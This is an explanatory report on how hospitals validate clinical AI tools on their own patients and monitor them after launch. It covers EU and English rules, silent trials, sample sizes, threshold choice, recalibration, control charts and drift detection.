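The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that makes a high-risk system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. The article doesn't require anyone to measure that tendency or show that the design reduces it. This is a weakness, because the trial in Pakistan of doctors trained in AI suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

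The Act also requires providers to use data that reflect the setting they intend the system for, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. That setting can be as broad as adult hospital patients in Europe, so meeting the data requirement doesn't show that the system works in a particular hospital.

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. These duties would help a hospital notice a failure,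 but none of them explicitly requires it to measure sensitivity or calibration on its own patients before it starts using the system.

Most of this does not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. On 2 December 2027, they start to apply to a separate list of uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. On 2 August 2028, they start to apply to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent conformity assessment under EU device law. This second group includes most imaging AI and much diagnostic software. Until then, hospitals depend mainly on the existing device rules, which require manufacturers to evaluate their products clinically and monitor them after sale.

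### The safety case in England

England already has a standard, DCB0160, that requires a health organisation to make its own case that a system is safe. The organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer's team keeps a hazard log, where it lists the ways the system could contribute to patient harm, rates each one and records what the organisation will do about it. The safety case report then sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use there. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to prepare its own safety case, which the hospital can build on.

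One hazard of a sepsis tool might be that a late laboratory result produces a falsely low score, so a nurse delays calling a doctor. The hospital could respond by displaying the age of the result, or by keeping its usual observation rounds whatever the score. Working through such cases makes staff consider the workflow as well as the software, while an accuracy test on stored records covers only the software.

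DCB0160 predates the current interest in AI and doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or a method for measuring it. A hospital might use the vendor's published accuracy as its evidence, and the document would look complete even if the patients in the vendor's data were quite different from its own. The standard makes the hospital responsible for the safety argument, but the quality of that argument depends on the clinical safety officer and the data available.

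### Who must show that a tool works at this hospital

| Regime | What the vendor must do | What the hospital must do | Explicit local accuracy test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Satisfy the FDA before sale | Report certain serious problems | No |
| US record certification from 28 December 2026 | No model card | Negotiate for information | No |
| Joint Commission guidance | Answer the hospital's questions, if it chooses | Assess and monitor tools voluntarily | Recommended at most |
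| EU AI Act, medical devices from August 2028 | Validate the system and state its accuracy | Oversee, monitor and report | No |
| English safety standards | Prepare a safety case for the product | Prepare a safety case for its use locally | No, but the case needs evidence |

None of these regimes clearly requires anyone to prove, before a tool goes live, that it is accurate at the hospital installing it, though England's comes closest. The dispute is over who should have to prove this.

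Vendors know how they built the model, which label they used and when they changed the version. They can also spread the cost of a test across many customers. Hundreds of hospitals use the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, and it would be wasteful for each to write its own analysis from scratch. But a vendor profits from a good result, can choose a flattering definition of the outcome, and often can't see what happened to the patients.

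The hospital has those outcomes, and it also chooses the threshold, the scanner settings and who receives the alert, all of which affect whether the tool works. The right threshold for Epic's second version, for example, differed widely between health systems. The objection to requiring local validation is that many hospitals lack the staff for it and some have too few patients. If a small hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year and its tool catches 40, the measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A strict requirement might also lead poorer hospitals to give up useful tools. According to Fierce Healthcare, rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas are already less likely to use predictive models.

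Shared testing bodies could pool expertise and patients. In 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of testing laboratories for the United States. With 500 cases from ten hospitals instead of 50 from one, the interval around 80% would narrow to about 76% to 83%. An independent body can also compare competing products on the same patients, as Qin and colleagues did with tuberculosis software, which few hospitals could do alone.

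Their study also found that thresholds from other countries did not transfer to South Africa, which shows a limit of shared testing. A pooled sensitivity of 80% could be an average of 90% at some hospitals and 65% at others. A rural hospital might learn little about its own patients from a laboratory run by large teaching hospitals, and a laboratory funded by vendors would have to show that it was willing to publish bad results.

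Dividing the work of testing among vendors, a shared body and hospitals seems more sensible than giving it all to one party. Vendors could be required to disclose how they built and tested a model and to announce every version change. A shared body could run the first independent test and supply the analysis software. Each hospital could then check the result on its own patients, with paid help for small hospitals. No study has compared patients' outcomes under these arrangements, so the case for dividing the work rests on who holds which information. Dividing it would also cost public money or raise the price of the tools, and the independent hospitals that test least are probably the least able to pay.

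## How a hospital tests a tool on its own patients

No set of rules clearly requires a local accuracy test, but some researchers think it should be the main evidence that a tool works. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should test every model on their own patients before deployment and repeatedly afterward.

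### The argument for recurring local validation

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's performance varies from place to place and over time.
2. A good result at a few other hospitals therefore doesn't settle how the model will perform at this one.
3. Hospitals can now recheck and update models often, as technology companies already do with theirs.
4. Recurring local validation should therefore replace external validation as the standard test.

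There is strong evidence that models can behave differently between hospitals and over time. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model needed very different thresholds at four health systems, and the kidney injury models at Veterans Affairs hospitals lost calibration over nine years. Some models do stay stable, like those at the two German hospitals, but a hospital can't know in advance whether its model will. Youssef and colleagues add that many inputs describe how a hospital works rather than the patient's body. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

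Passing a test elsewhere doesn't seem enough to show that a tool will work locally, especially since researchers often choose external datasets because they are available. But results from other hospitals can still be informative. If a sepsis tool has failed at three similar hospitals, a fourth can skip testing it.

Software can recalculate a model's accuracy every night, but someone first has to establish which patients had the condition, and that can take weeks or years. Only about 15% of independent US hospitals both use predictive models and have tested most of them for accuracy at least once, so many hospitals are a long way from testing regularly.

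Even if all three premises were true, local tests shouldn't necessarily replace external ones. Many hospitals see too few cases to measure accuracy well, and repeating the same work at each of them every year would be expensive. Local tests can also miss faults that a test elsewhere would reveal. A pneumonia detector that has learned to recognise the wards' portable X-ray machine may pass a local test, then fail when the hospital replaces the machine. A test at a hospital with different machines would reveal the problem at once.

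Local validation only partly protects the first patients. Youssef and colleagues would start with past records and then run a silent trial, in which staff don't see the tool's output, so nobody's care would depend on an untested score. But they also say that local validation can measure a tool's usefulness, which depends on what staff do with the output. A hospital can't measure that until staff see the output, and when they first do, the only evidence about its effect on patients comes from other hospitals.

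The first two premises hold, and they are enough to justify a local test, but not to justify doing without external evidence. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends external validation on new data from the target population, with the same variables and outcome definition as in development. When a hospital buys a tool from a vendor, the target population is its own patients, so this external validation is also a local validation.

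### Whether a model should work everywhere

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) question whether broad validity is the right aim. They imagine a specialist hospital, A, that builds a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model helps A prevent outbreaks. A rural partner, hospital B, adopts the model but gets poor results because it lacks A's programme to control antibiotic use.

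They see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. They think demanding universal rules often produces a model that is mediocre at many sites instead of good at one, because local habits can be highly predictive.

This is convincing for hospital A, which built the model and tested it on its own later patients. Most hospitals that buy software are in B's position, and the example gives them a reason to test before adopting. A can also learn from the failure at B that the model depends on the antibiotic programme and will need updating if the programme ends.

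Futoma and colleagues accept that broad validity matters for some purposes, such as finding biomarkers that predict a dangerous immune reaction in COVID-19. They also note that one hospital can reuse another's methods for preparing data and testing a model, even when the model itself doesn't transfer.

### The decision and the inputs

A local test should start with a written statement of who will see the tool's output, for which patients, and what they will do differently. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester had to decide this for Annalise, software that detects up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. It can mark the findings for the person reading the image, or work in the background and move some X-rays up the reporting queue. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) tested only the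 queue function, so they had to work out which findings should move an X-ray forward but could ignore how accurately the software outlined them.

The statement should also specify the label. For a sepsis alert, the hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis and decide how early an alert must come to count as correct.

The hospital then checks that the right data reach the model in the right form. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show how much can go wrong at this stage. Their model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data and 0.50 on new patients at the children's hospital in Toronto. The team first tried to correct for differences in the infants' ages and in the balance of left and right kidneys:

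| Change to the model or data | AUROC on the new patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Age and side of the kidney added as inputs | 0.51 |
| The same, with every age set to zero | 0.57 |
| The same, with every side set to zero | 0.54 |
| Age and side added, and images saved in the original file format | 0.85 |

Nearly all of the loss came from the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and this difference affected the model's output even after the same cropping and adjustment. A hospital that checked only sensitivity would have missed the failure, because at the chosen threshold the model classified every new kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

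PACS-AI is free software for running imaging models inside a hospital, and six Canadian centres have installed it. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report that a model could give inconsistent results depending on which software library processed the images. They now ship models with 10 benchmark examinations so that each centre can quickly check that it gets the same predictions as the developers.

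This check might not have caught the Toronto fault, because benchmark files arrive in the format the developers used. A hospital should also send some of its own examinations through the whole system and look at what reaches the model. For a risk score, staff can compare the model's inputs with the chart for a few dozen patients, checking units, drug codes and times. A lactate value, for example, is about nine times higher in mg/dL than in mmol/L.

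### Past records and the silent trial

Once the inputs are right, the hospital can run the tool on past patients. This is quick, and past records can supply many cases of an uncommon disease. The main risk is using information that wasn't available when the tool would have run, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk added after discharge.

In Greater Manchester, the team linked the regional cancer registry to the X-ray archive and found 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer and an abnormal X-ray in the six months before diagnosis. With the settings the trusts eventually chose, the software flagged 95.9% of them. That figure excludes cancers that were invisible on the X-ray or that the original report didn't mention. Bramley and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers can't be seen on a chest X-ray. If 20% can't be seen and the software flags none of those, it catches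 about 77% of all lung cancers.

The hospital next runs a silent trial on new patients, with the tool's output hidden from staff. The trial tests the live data feed, including late results and missing values that stored records can hide. It is also the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before the tool influences the outcomes it predicts.

Staff should record every case in which the tool gives no answer. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three PACS-AI models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries generated 607 jobs in about six weeks of 2026, and 92 (15%) failed because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. It made sense for the models not to run on those studies, but an accuracy figure for the other 85% of jobs doesn't cover them.

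*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model before the silent trial and counting how often it is run on patients it wasn't built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests, for example on images distorted by metal implants.

If the outcome that matters takes years to appear, a hospital may have to use an earlier one. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing one that correlates with it. In breast screening, for example, a hospital could count cancers found by biopsy soon after the mammogram. Cancers missed by both the radiologist and the software would not count as misses until they were diagnosed, perhaps two years later, so sensitivity would look too high at first.

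A silent trial can't show whether the tool helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can't directly show that the tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time, because nobody is using the output.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found huge variation in how silent trials are run and what they measure. Some trials concentrated on measures with little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist yet, but an international project called CANAIRI is writing some and would like silent trials to become mandatory. Until then, a vendor that says it ran a silent trial could be describing almost any kind of test, so a hospital should ask how many patients had the condition and who checked.

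It is also unclear how well a silent trial predicts what happens after launch. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18, few of which followed a tool in live use.

### How many patients the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition. For an expected sensitivity *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

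Patients with the condition = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246. The total number of patients depends on how common the condition is:

| Margin of error | Patients with the condition | Admissions, if 7% have sepsis | Mammograms, if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 900 | 10,000 |
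| 5 points | 246 | 3,500 | 41,000 |
| 2.5 points | 984 | 14,000 | 164,000 |

A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year could therefore measure the sensitivity of a sepsis alert to within 5 percentage points in about four months. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would need four years to do the same for software that reads mammograms, and the vendor would probably have replaced it by then.

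The formula assumes that each case is independent, but several scans of one infant are less informative than the same number of scans from different infants. In the second silent trial in Toronto, the 75 observations of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 patients, so the sensitivity of 97% is less certain than it looks.

A hospital needs far fewer patients to detect a gross failure. If a tool's true sensitivity is 80%, it will catch 10 or fewer of 20 cases only about three times in 1,000. A hospital that sees such a result has good reason to stop, and at a sepsis rate of 7% it would need fewer than 300 admissions to collect the 20 cases. This weakens the small-sample objection to local validation, because a hospital can detect faults like the one in Toronto without measuring performance precisely.

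### Setting the threshold and correcting the risks

The silent trial shows how many alerts each threshold would produce. The hospital can then compare that workload with the harm of missing a case.

The Greater Manchester trusts compared three settings, each with a different list of findings that would move an X-ray forward. They measured sensitivity on the 1,282 known cancers and workload on 13,802 X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024. The last column uses Bramley and colleagues' assumption that 1% of the GPs' patients (138) had a detectable cancer.

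| Findings on the list | Sensitivity | Share of X-rays moved forward | X-rays moved forward per day | Cancers not moved forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 25 | 13 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 50 | 6 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 87 | 4 |

Increasing the number of findings from 18 to 32 moves about 210 more X-rays forward for each additional cancer, while increasing it from 32 to 41 moves more than 1,100. The trusts chose the 32 findings, which a group of radiologists, radiographers and chest doctors had selected after seeing these figures.

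A miss is less harmful here than in most uses of AI, because somebody still reads the X-ray, only later. A false alert also delays other X-rays by moving one ahead of them in the queue. If nobody read the X-rays that a tool missed, the 41 findings might be worth the extra work. If staff can't handle the alerts at the threshold that the medical harm would justify, the hospital needs more staff or a better tool. Lowering the threshold anyway would mostly produce alerts that nobody has time to read.

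The trusts chose the settings and tested them on the same patients, so the figures probably overstate performance a little, as Bramley and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the authors also work for the companies that supplied the software and the platform.

In Toronto, clinicians wanted a sensitivity of 90% because a missed obstruction can be very harmful. They set the threshold on the development data. In the second silent trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 and reached 97% sensitivity, but it flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys. A threshold can therefore be wrong for a new group of patients even when the model ranks them well. Raising the threshold would have brought sensitivity closer to the target and reduced false alarms.

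If the tool displays a risk, the hospital should also compare the predicted risks with what happened. When they disagree, it can often correct them with a simple formula:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Analysts find the intercept *a* and slope *b* by fitting a logistic regression to the local outcomes, with the model's original log-odds as the only input. If *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 78%, 50% becomes 38%, and 10% becomes 9%. An alert that used to fire at 50% must now fire at 38% to flag the same people.

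A hospital with few cases should usually estimate only *a* and leave *b* at 1, because a slope based on a couple of dozen events is mostly noise. Youssef and colleagues recommend going further and fine-tuning the model itself on the silent trial's data. After either change, the hospital needs to test the result on new patients. The Toronto team, for example, retrained its model on data from the first silent trial and tested it on data from the second.

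### Patient groups and clinicians

A tool can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients, so the hospital should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately by sex, age, ethnicity, scanner and ward. This is difficult because each group needs enough cases of its own.

Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every group that had an obstructed kidney, and take this as support for the model's safety. But the 100% for girls rests on six observations. If the model caught all six, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 54%. The 100% for infants with swelling in both kidneys rests on a single obstructed kidney. A hospital with so few cases in a group should report that group as untested, and perhaps ask other hospitals for cases.

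Next, the hospital needs to see how its own clinicians use the tool. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians with and without AI, looking at changed decisions, reading time, extra tests and serious errors. For this comparison, the hospital can use mistakes the tool made on the hospital's patients during the silent trial, since staff will meet errors like these in practice. Clinicians can judge some of these cases without the tool, then again some weeks later with it, mixed in with cases the tool got right. If they do worse on the tool's mistakes when they use it, the difference is a measure of automation bias.

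The test should include the people who will use the tool. Kadoury and colleagues report that a model for judging the right side of the heart improved medical students' accuracy by 20.5 percentage points (to 64.0%) but cardiologists' by only 5.5 (to 77.6%). A hospital that tested the model only with students would overestimate how much it helps cardiologists.

Asking clinicians whether they agree with a tool's output is easier, but it's a poor way to measure accuracy. In Montreal, 78% of 638 ratings were positive over 13 weeks, but they covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians were more likely to review flagged or doubtful cases. Kadoury and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement rates as unbiased estimates of accuracy. Clinicians who trust a tool too much will also tend to agree with it.

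### Rules for launch and withdrawal

Before it sees the data, the hospital should write down what result would justify a launch. After months of work, the team that installed the tool will want to use it, and a disappointing sensitivity can start to look acceptable. Trying several thresholds and definitions of the disease, then reporting only the best result, can also make a poor tool look acceptable.

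A hospital could launch a sepsis alert only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 70%. A tool that caught 80% of 246 cases would pass, but with only 50 cases it would need to catch at least 42, or 84%. This rule is harder for small hospitals to meet, but it guards against launching a poor tool because of a lucky result. The hospital could also limit the number of alerts per shift and the share of patients without a score, and require a minimum performance in each group with enough cases.

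The hospital should also set rules for withdrawing the tool, naming the results that would lead it to suspend the tool, the person who can switch it off without calling a meeting, and what staff will do while it is off. On PACS-AI, a model goes back to silent mode for another test if its performance in some group falls too far, and the hospital returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. In England, the hospital could put these rules in the safety case, for which the Greater Manchester trusts also used their silent trial.

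### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would need about five years to collect 246. It can still check the inputs and look for gross failure, but it needs outside help or a different study design for a more precise estimate.

A hospital could pool its cases with other hospitals. The seven Greater Manchester trusts had 1,282 cancers in total, an average of about 183 each. Each trust should also look at its own results, because a pooled figure can hide a trust where the tool does badly. With 183 cancers and a sensitivity of 96%, the margin of error would be only about 3 percentage points.

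A regional centre could also test the tool for every hospital in its area. Kadoury and colleagues point out that the same packaged model can run on several hospitals' image archives without the images leaving any hospital. This spares small hospitals the analysis, but each site still needs its own connection to the image archive and access to a powerful graphics processor. The team found day-to-day operations harder than the work on the models, and only two of the six centres use PACS-AI prospectively so far. A regional test on past images can't show how a small hospital's staff would respond to the output, or whether the hospital's live data arrive on time.

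An enriched sample contains a much larger share of patients with the disease than the hospital normally sees. To test an AI tool that reads mammograms, a clinic could take 246 known cancers from its records and about 400 randomly chosen women without cancer. With fewer than 700 examinations, it could measure a sensitivity near 80% to within 5 points and a specificity near 90% to within 3. An unselected sample would need about 41,000 examinations to include as many cancers.

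The clinic would then have to calculate the positive predictive value from an assumed prevalence, and a wrong assumption can change the result greatly. Bramley and colleagues found that specificity in Greater Manchester hardly changed when they varied the assumed cancer rate from 0.5% to 2%. Over that same range, the positive predictive value would rise from about 2% to 9%.

Known cases can also differ from the comparison group in misleading ways. The Greater Manchester cancer patients were on average 12 years older than the people GPs had referred, and the software found more worn spines and thin bones among them. A hospital that chose findings only because they were more common in cancer patients might prioritize elderly people's X-rays. Matching the two groups by age would reduce this problem, but undiagnosed cancers would still be missing from the known cases.

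Soliman's framework for community hospitals, the cheapest option, alters public lung scans to imitate other scanner settings. It needs no raw data from the scanner, and he suggests running it alongside routine equipment checks. He found that sensitivity fell with 5 mm slices at every threshold he tried.

The framework provides little evidence of accuracy on the hospital's own patients, because it uses none of them. Results can also vary widely from scan to scan. In Soliman's pilot, the model found none of the ten nodules in one patient, even in the unaltered images. A community hospital could use the framework to rule out a setting, then check the software on about 20 of its own confirmed cases before deciding whether to go further.

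## Monitoring a tool after it goes live

A test before launch shows how a tool performs with the patients, equipment and staff the hospital has at the time. Any of these can change, so the hospital has to keep checking the model's input data, its scores and alerts, and how well those match patients' outcomes.

| What the hospital watches | How soon it knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing values, late results, changed distributions | Minutes to days | A change in the risk that the same inputs indicate |
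| Outputs: alert rate, spread of scores, patients without a score | Hours to days | Errors that cancel out in the totals |
| Performance: sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration | Weeks to years | Small or slow declines, and the effect of treatment on the outcome |

Input checks take the least effort. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the published methods, and one of the simplest is to track the share of requests that contain enough data for a prediction. A sudden drop in that share suggests a broken data feed. A change in the distribution of inputs is harder to interpret, because its effect on performance is unpredictable. At Clalit, for example, a new laboratory kit shifted one input for 18 months but hardly changed the predictions.

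Distribution checks cover groups of patients, so they can miss a single bad value. Guan and colleagues use the term "hard failure" for a confident wrong prediction caused by one extreme laboratory result or unreadable image. A range check on each value before it reaches the model can prevent the most obvious of these failures.

The alert rate is nearly as quick to measure, and it shows sudden changes such as the jump in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. But it can stay steady even if the tool becomes less accurate. The tool in the first section raised 170 alerts per 1,000 patients, 80 of them correct. If only 70 were correct later and 100 were false, the total would still be 170.

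Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether the tool is right, but they arrive late. Sometimes an earlier outcome can be used instead. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to judge a model of 30-day mortality by deaths in the first five days. The hospital gets an answer 25 days sooner, but it may not notice if the model predicts early deaths well and later ones badly.

Language models need a further check because the vendor may change the version. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when it was asked them again several months later. A hospital could rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers every week, allowing for normal variation in the model's answers. This wouldn't detect a change in the patients, since the cases stay the same.

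### How long a control chart takes to notice a decline

Monthly results vary by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a bad month reflects more than chance. One such rule is a control chart, in which analysts update a statistic as data arrive and an alarm is triggered when the statistic crosses a limit (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

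Suppose 30 patients a month have sepsis and the tool normally catches 80% of them. The standard error of one month's sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. A common alarm threshold is three standard errors below the average, which here is about 58%, so the alarm goes off only if the tool catches 17 or fewer of the 30 patients. If the tool's underlying sensitivity is still 80%, that happens by chance about once in 27 years.

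If sensitivity falls to 70%, each month has only an 8% chance of crossing the limit, so the hospital waits about a year on average for that to happen. By then the tool has missed roughly 35 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity.

The monthly chart is slow because each point uses only that month's cases. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total across months. One simple version adds 3 points for every missed case and subtracts 1 for every case caught, but the total never goes below zero. At 80% sensitivity the total tends to fall, because the average case changes it by 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2 points. At 70% it tends to rise by 0.2 points per case until it reaches the alarm level.

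| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a fall to 70% | Average wait after a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, three standard errors | 27 years | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Monthly, two standard errors | 3 years | 3.7 months | 1.4 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 40 points | 31 years | 5.6 months | 2.1 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 30 points | 7 years | 3.9 months | 1.6 months |
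| CUSUM, alarm at 20 points | 18 months | 2.3 months | 1.0 months |

With the alarm at 40 points, the CUSUM chart gives about as few false alarms as the three-standard-error chart and detects the fall to 70% in half the time. Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection further but produces more false alarms. The methods differ less when the decline is large, since one or two very bad months are enough to trigger either alarm. These figures assume that cases are independent and that the hospital eventually identifies every case, including those the tool missed.

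False alarms also add up across tools. A hospital that monitors 20 tools, each with a CUSUM alarm at 30 points, should expect a false alarm every four or five months. Separate charts for women, older patients or each scanner would multiply the false alarms. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would wait more than three years for the 40-point chart to detect the fall to 70%. It would have to pool its cases with other hospitals or accept more false alarms.

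Feng and colleagues point out that AUROC is an easy measure to interpret but is slow to reveal a problem because it is so coarse. Checking whether predicted risks are too extreme for any type of patient can be faster. But an alarm from that check is harder to interpret, because it may concern a very small group or a fault that was there from the start.

### The Toronto pipeline

If outcomes take months to arrive, the hospital may want a warning that doesn't depend on them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built one and tested it on the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model it monitors predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. That model has 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests, imaging reports, transfusions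 and administrative details.

Testing 91 inputs separately would produce many false alarms. The pipeline instead runs data from recent patients and a reference group through a neural network and tests whether the distributions of predictions differ. Input changes that don't affect the predictions therefore tend not to trigger an alarm.

The pipeline detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). Accuracy fell in several groups of patients after these changes, and AUROC dropped by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease. The pipeline found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage.

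Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift when they compared the pandemic with earlier years, but when they used a 14-day rolling window, they detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. A short window shows a brief disruption sooner but contains fewer patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used chest X-rays from before and after the emergence of COVID-19, found that detection depends heavily on sample size and that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in the inputs.

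The Toronto study simulated deployment on past records, so it can't show how staff would have responded to the warnings. Like any method that doesn't use outcome data, the pipeline would miss a new treatment that lowered the death rate among patients with the same test results.

### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

The Toronto pipeline looks for changes in groups of patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to identify the individual cases in which a tool is likely to be wrong. The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, consists of five neural networks that look for bleeding in the brain on the same CT scan as the tool. The more of them agree with the tool, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer. The method works with commercial products because it requires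 only the scan and the tool's final answer.

The researchers trained the five networks on 18,370 public scans and tested them on 2,919 scans from Stanford, alongside an FDA-cleared product:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was wrong about four times as often when at least one network disagreed with it as when all five agreed, but disagreement is only a proxy for error. In 848 cases, at least one network disagreed although the product was right, often because the bleed was faint or because something else on the scan, such as a calcification, looked like blood. All five networks also agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. The networks were all trained on the same collection of scans, and a bleed that is hard for one network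 to detect is often hard for the others.

Errors shared by the product and all five networks are the dangerous ones because, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, unanimous agreement could give clinicians false confidence. Of the 138 errors, 117 appear to have been bleeds that all six missed. This figure assumes that the published counts of positive and negative cases refer to the product's answers, the only reading that matches the make-up of the test set.

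The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. The researchers assumed that a radiologist would review any positive result that at most two of the five networks agreed with, and would always reach the correct answer. At a prevalence of 5%, this raised accuracy for positive results by 38% in relative terms, with unnecessary reviews in only 0.14% of cases. Negative results were reviewed only if all five networks disagreed with the product, which raised accuracy by 0.41%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. Real radiologists wouldn't correct every error, so the gains would be smaller in practice.

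Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement over time to detect drift, but they didn't test this. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by five of the same researchers, urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. Such a requirement may be sensible, but a test on stored scans from one institution is weak evidence for requiring Fang and colleagues' method in particular.

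### Measuring accuracy when staff act on the alerts

When staff treat a flagged patient and prevent a case, the alert looks false in the records. In the earlier ward example, staff prevented 40 of the 100 cases that would have occurred among 200 flagged patients, so the recorded positive predictive value was 30% instead of 50%. A control chart based on those records could wrongly signal that the tool's performance had dropped.

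*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses TREWS, a sepsis warning system, to show how treatment can bias a tool's recorded accuracy. According to the paper, TREWS estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone, but the hospital can't observe that outcome in patients who received additional treatment. If the resulting bias stayed constant, a change in recorded accuracy would still be a useful sign that the tool's performance had changed. But the bias will change if nurses' trust in the alerts changes.

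The cleanest solution is to withhold a random sample of alerts. If the ward withheld 10% of its 200 alerts, about 10 of those 20 patients would become ill, which would reveal the true value of 50%. To estimate accuracy for the whole ward, analysts would count each of the 20 patients ten times, so that they represent all 200 flagged patients.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested this approach in a simulation with Stanford records. The models predict the results of three common blood tests and advise doctors not to order a test whose result is predictable. If doctors comply, the hospital never learns those results and is left with the ones that are hard to predict. The recorded AUROC was up to 20% too low, enough for a hospital to abandon a good tool. Withholding some alerts at random and reweighting the results recovered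 the true AUROC.

In that example, withholding an alert leads to an unnecessary blood test for the patient. On the ward, the harm could be much greater. Of 20 flagged patients, about 6 would become ill with the alerts and 10 without them, so withholding the alerts to measure their effect would harm about four people. The ethical objection is that the hospital would deliberately hide a warning about these patients from the people who could help them.

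The usual defence of withholding alerts from some patients is that nobody knows whether an alert helps until someone has compared patients with and without it. Downing and colleagues withheld sepsis alerts at random in their 2019 trial and found no measurable effect on antibiotic orders. Patients whose alerts are withheld still receive ordinary care, and a faulty tool that nobody can evaluate may harm many more people. This defence is convincing for a new alert of uncertain value but weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. A hospital could limit withholding to scores just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, and ask an ethics committee to set a stopping date. The hospital would then learn little about whether alerts help the patients with the highest scores.

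Another option is to compare flagged patients whom staff treated with similar ones whom they didn't. This doesn't require withholding alerts, but it works only if the records contain the reasons staff treated one patient and not the other. A nurse may have noticed that one of them looked grey and not written it down. The comparison also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk, and there may be none among those with the highest scores. Feng and colleagues note that without an adjustment for treatment, the positive predictive value will look too low and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition) too high.

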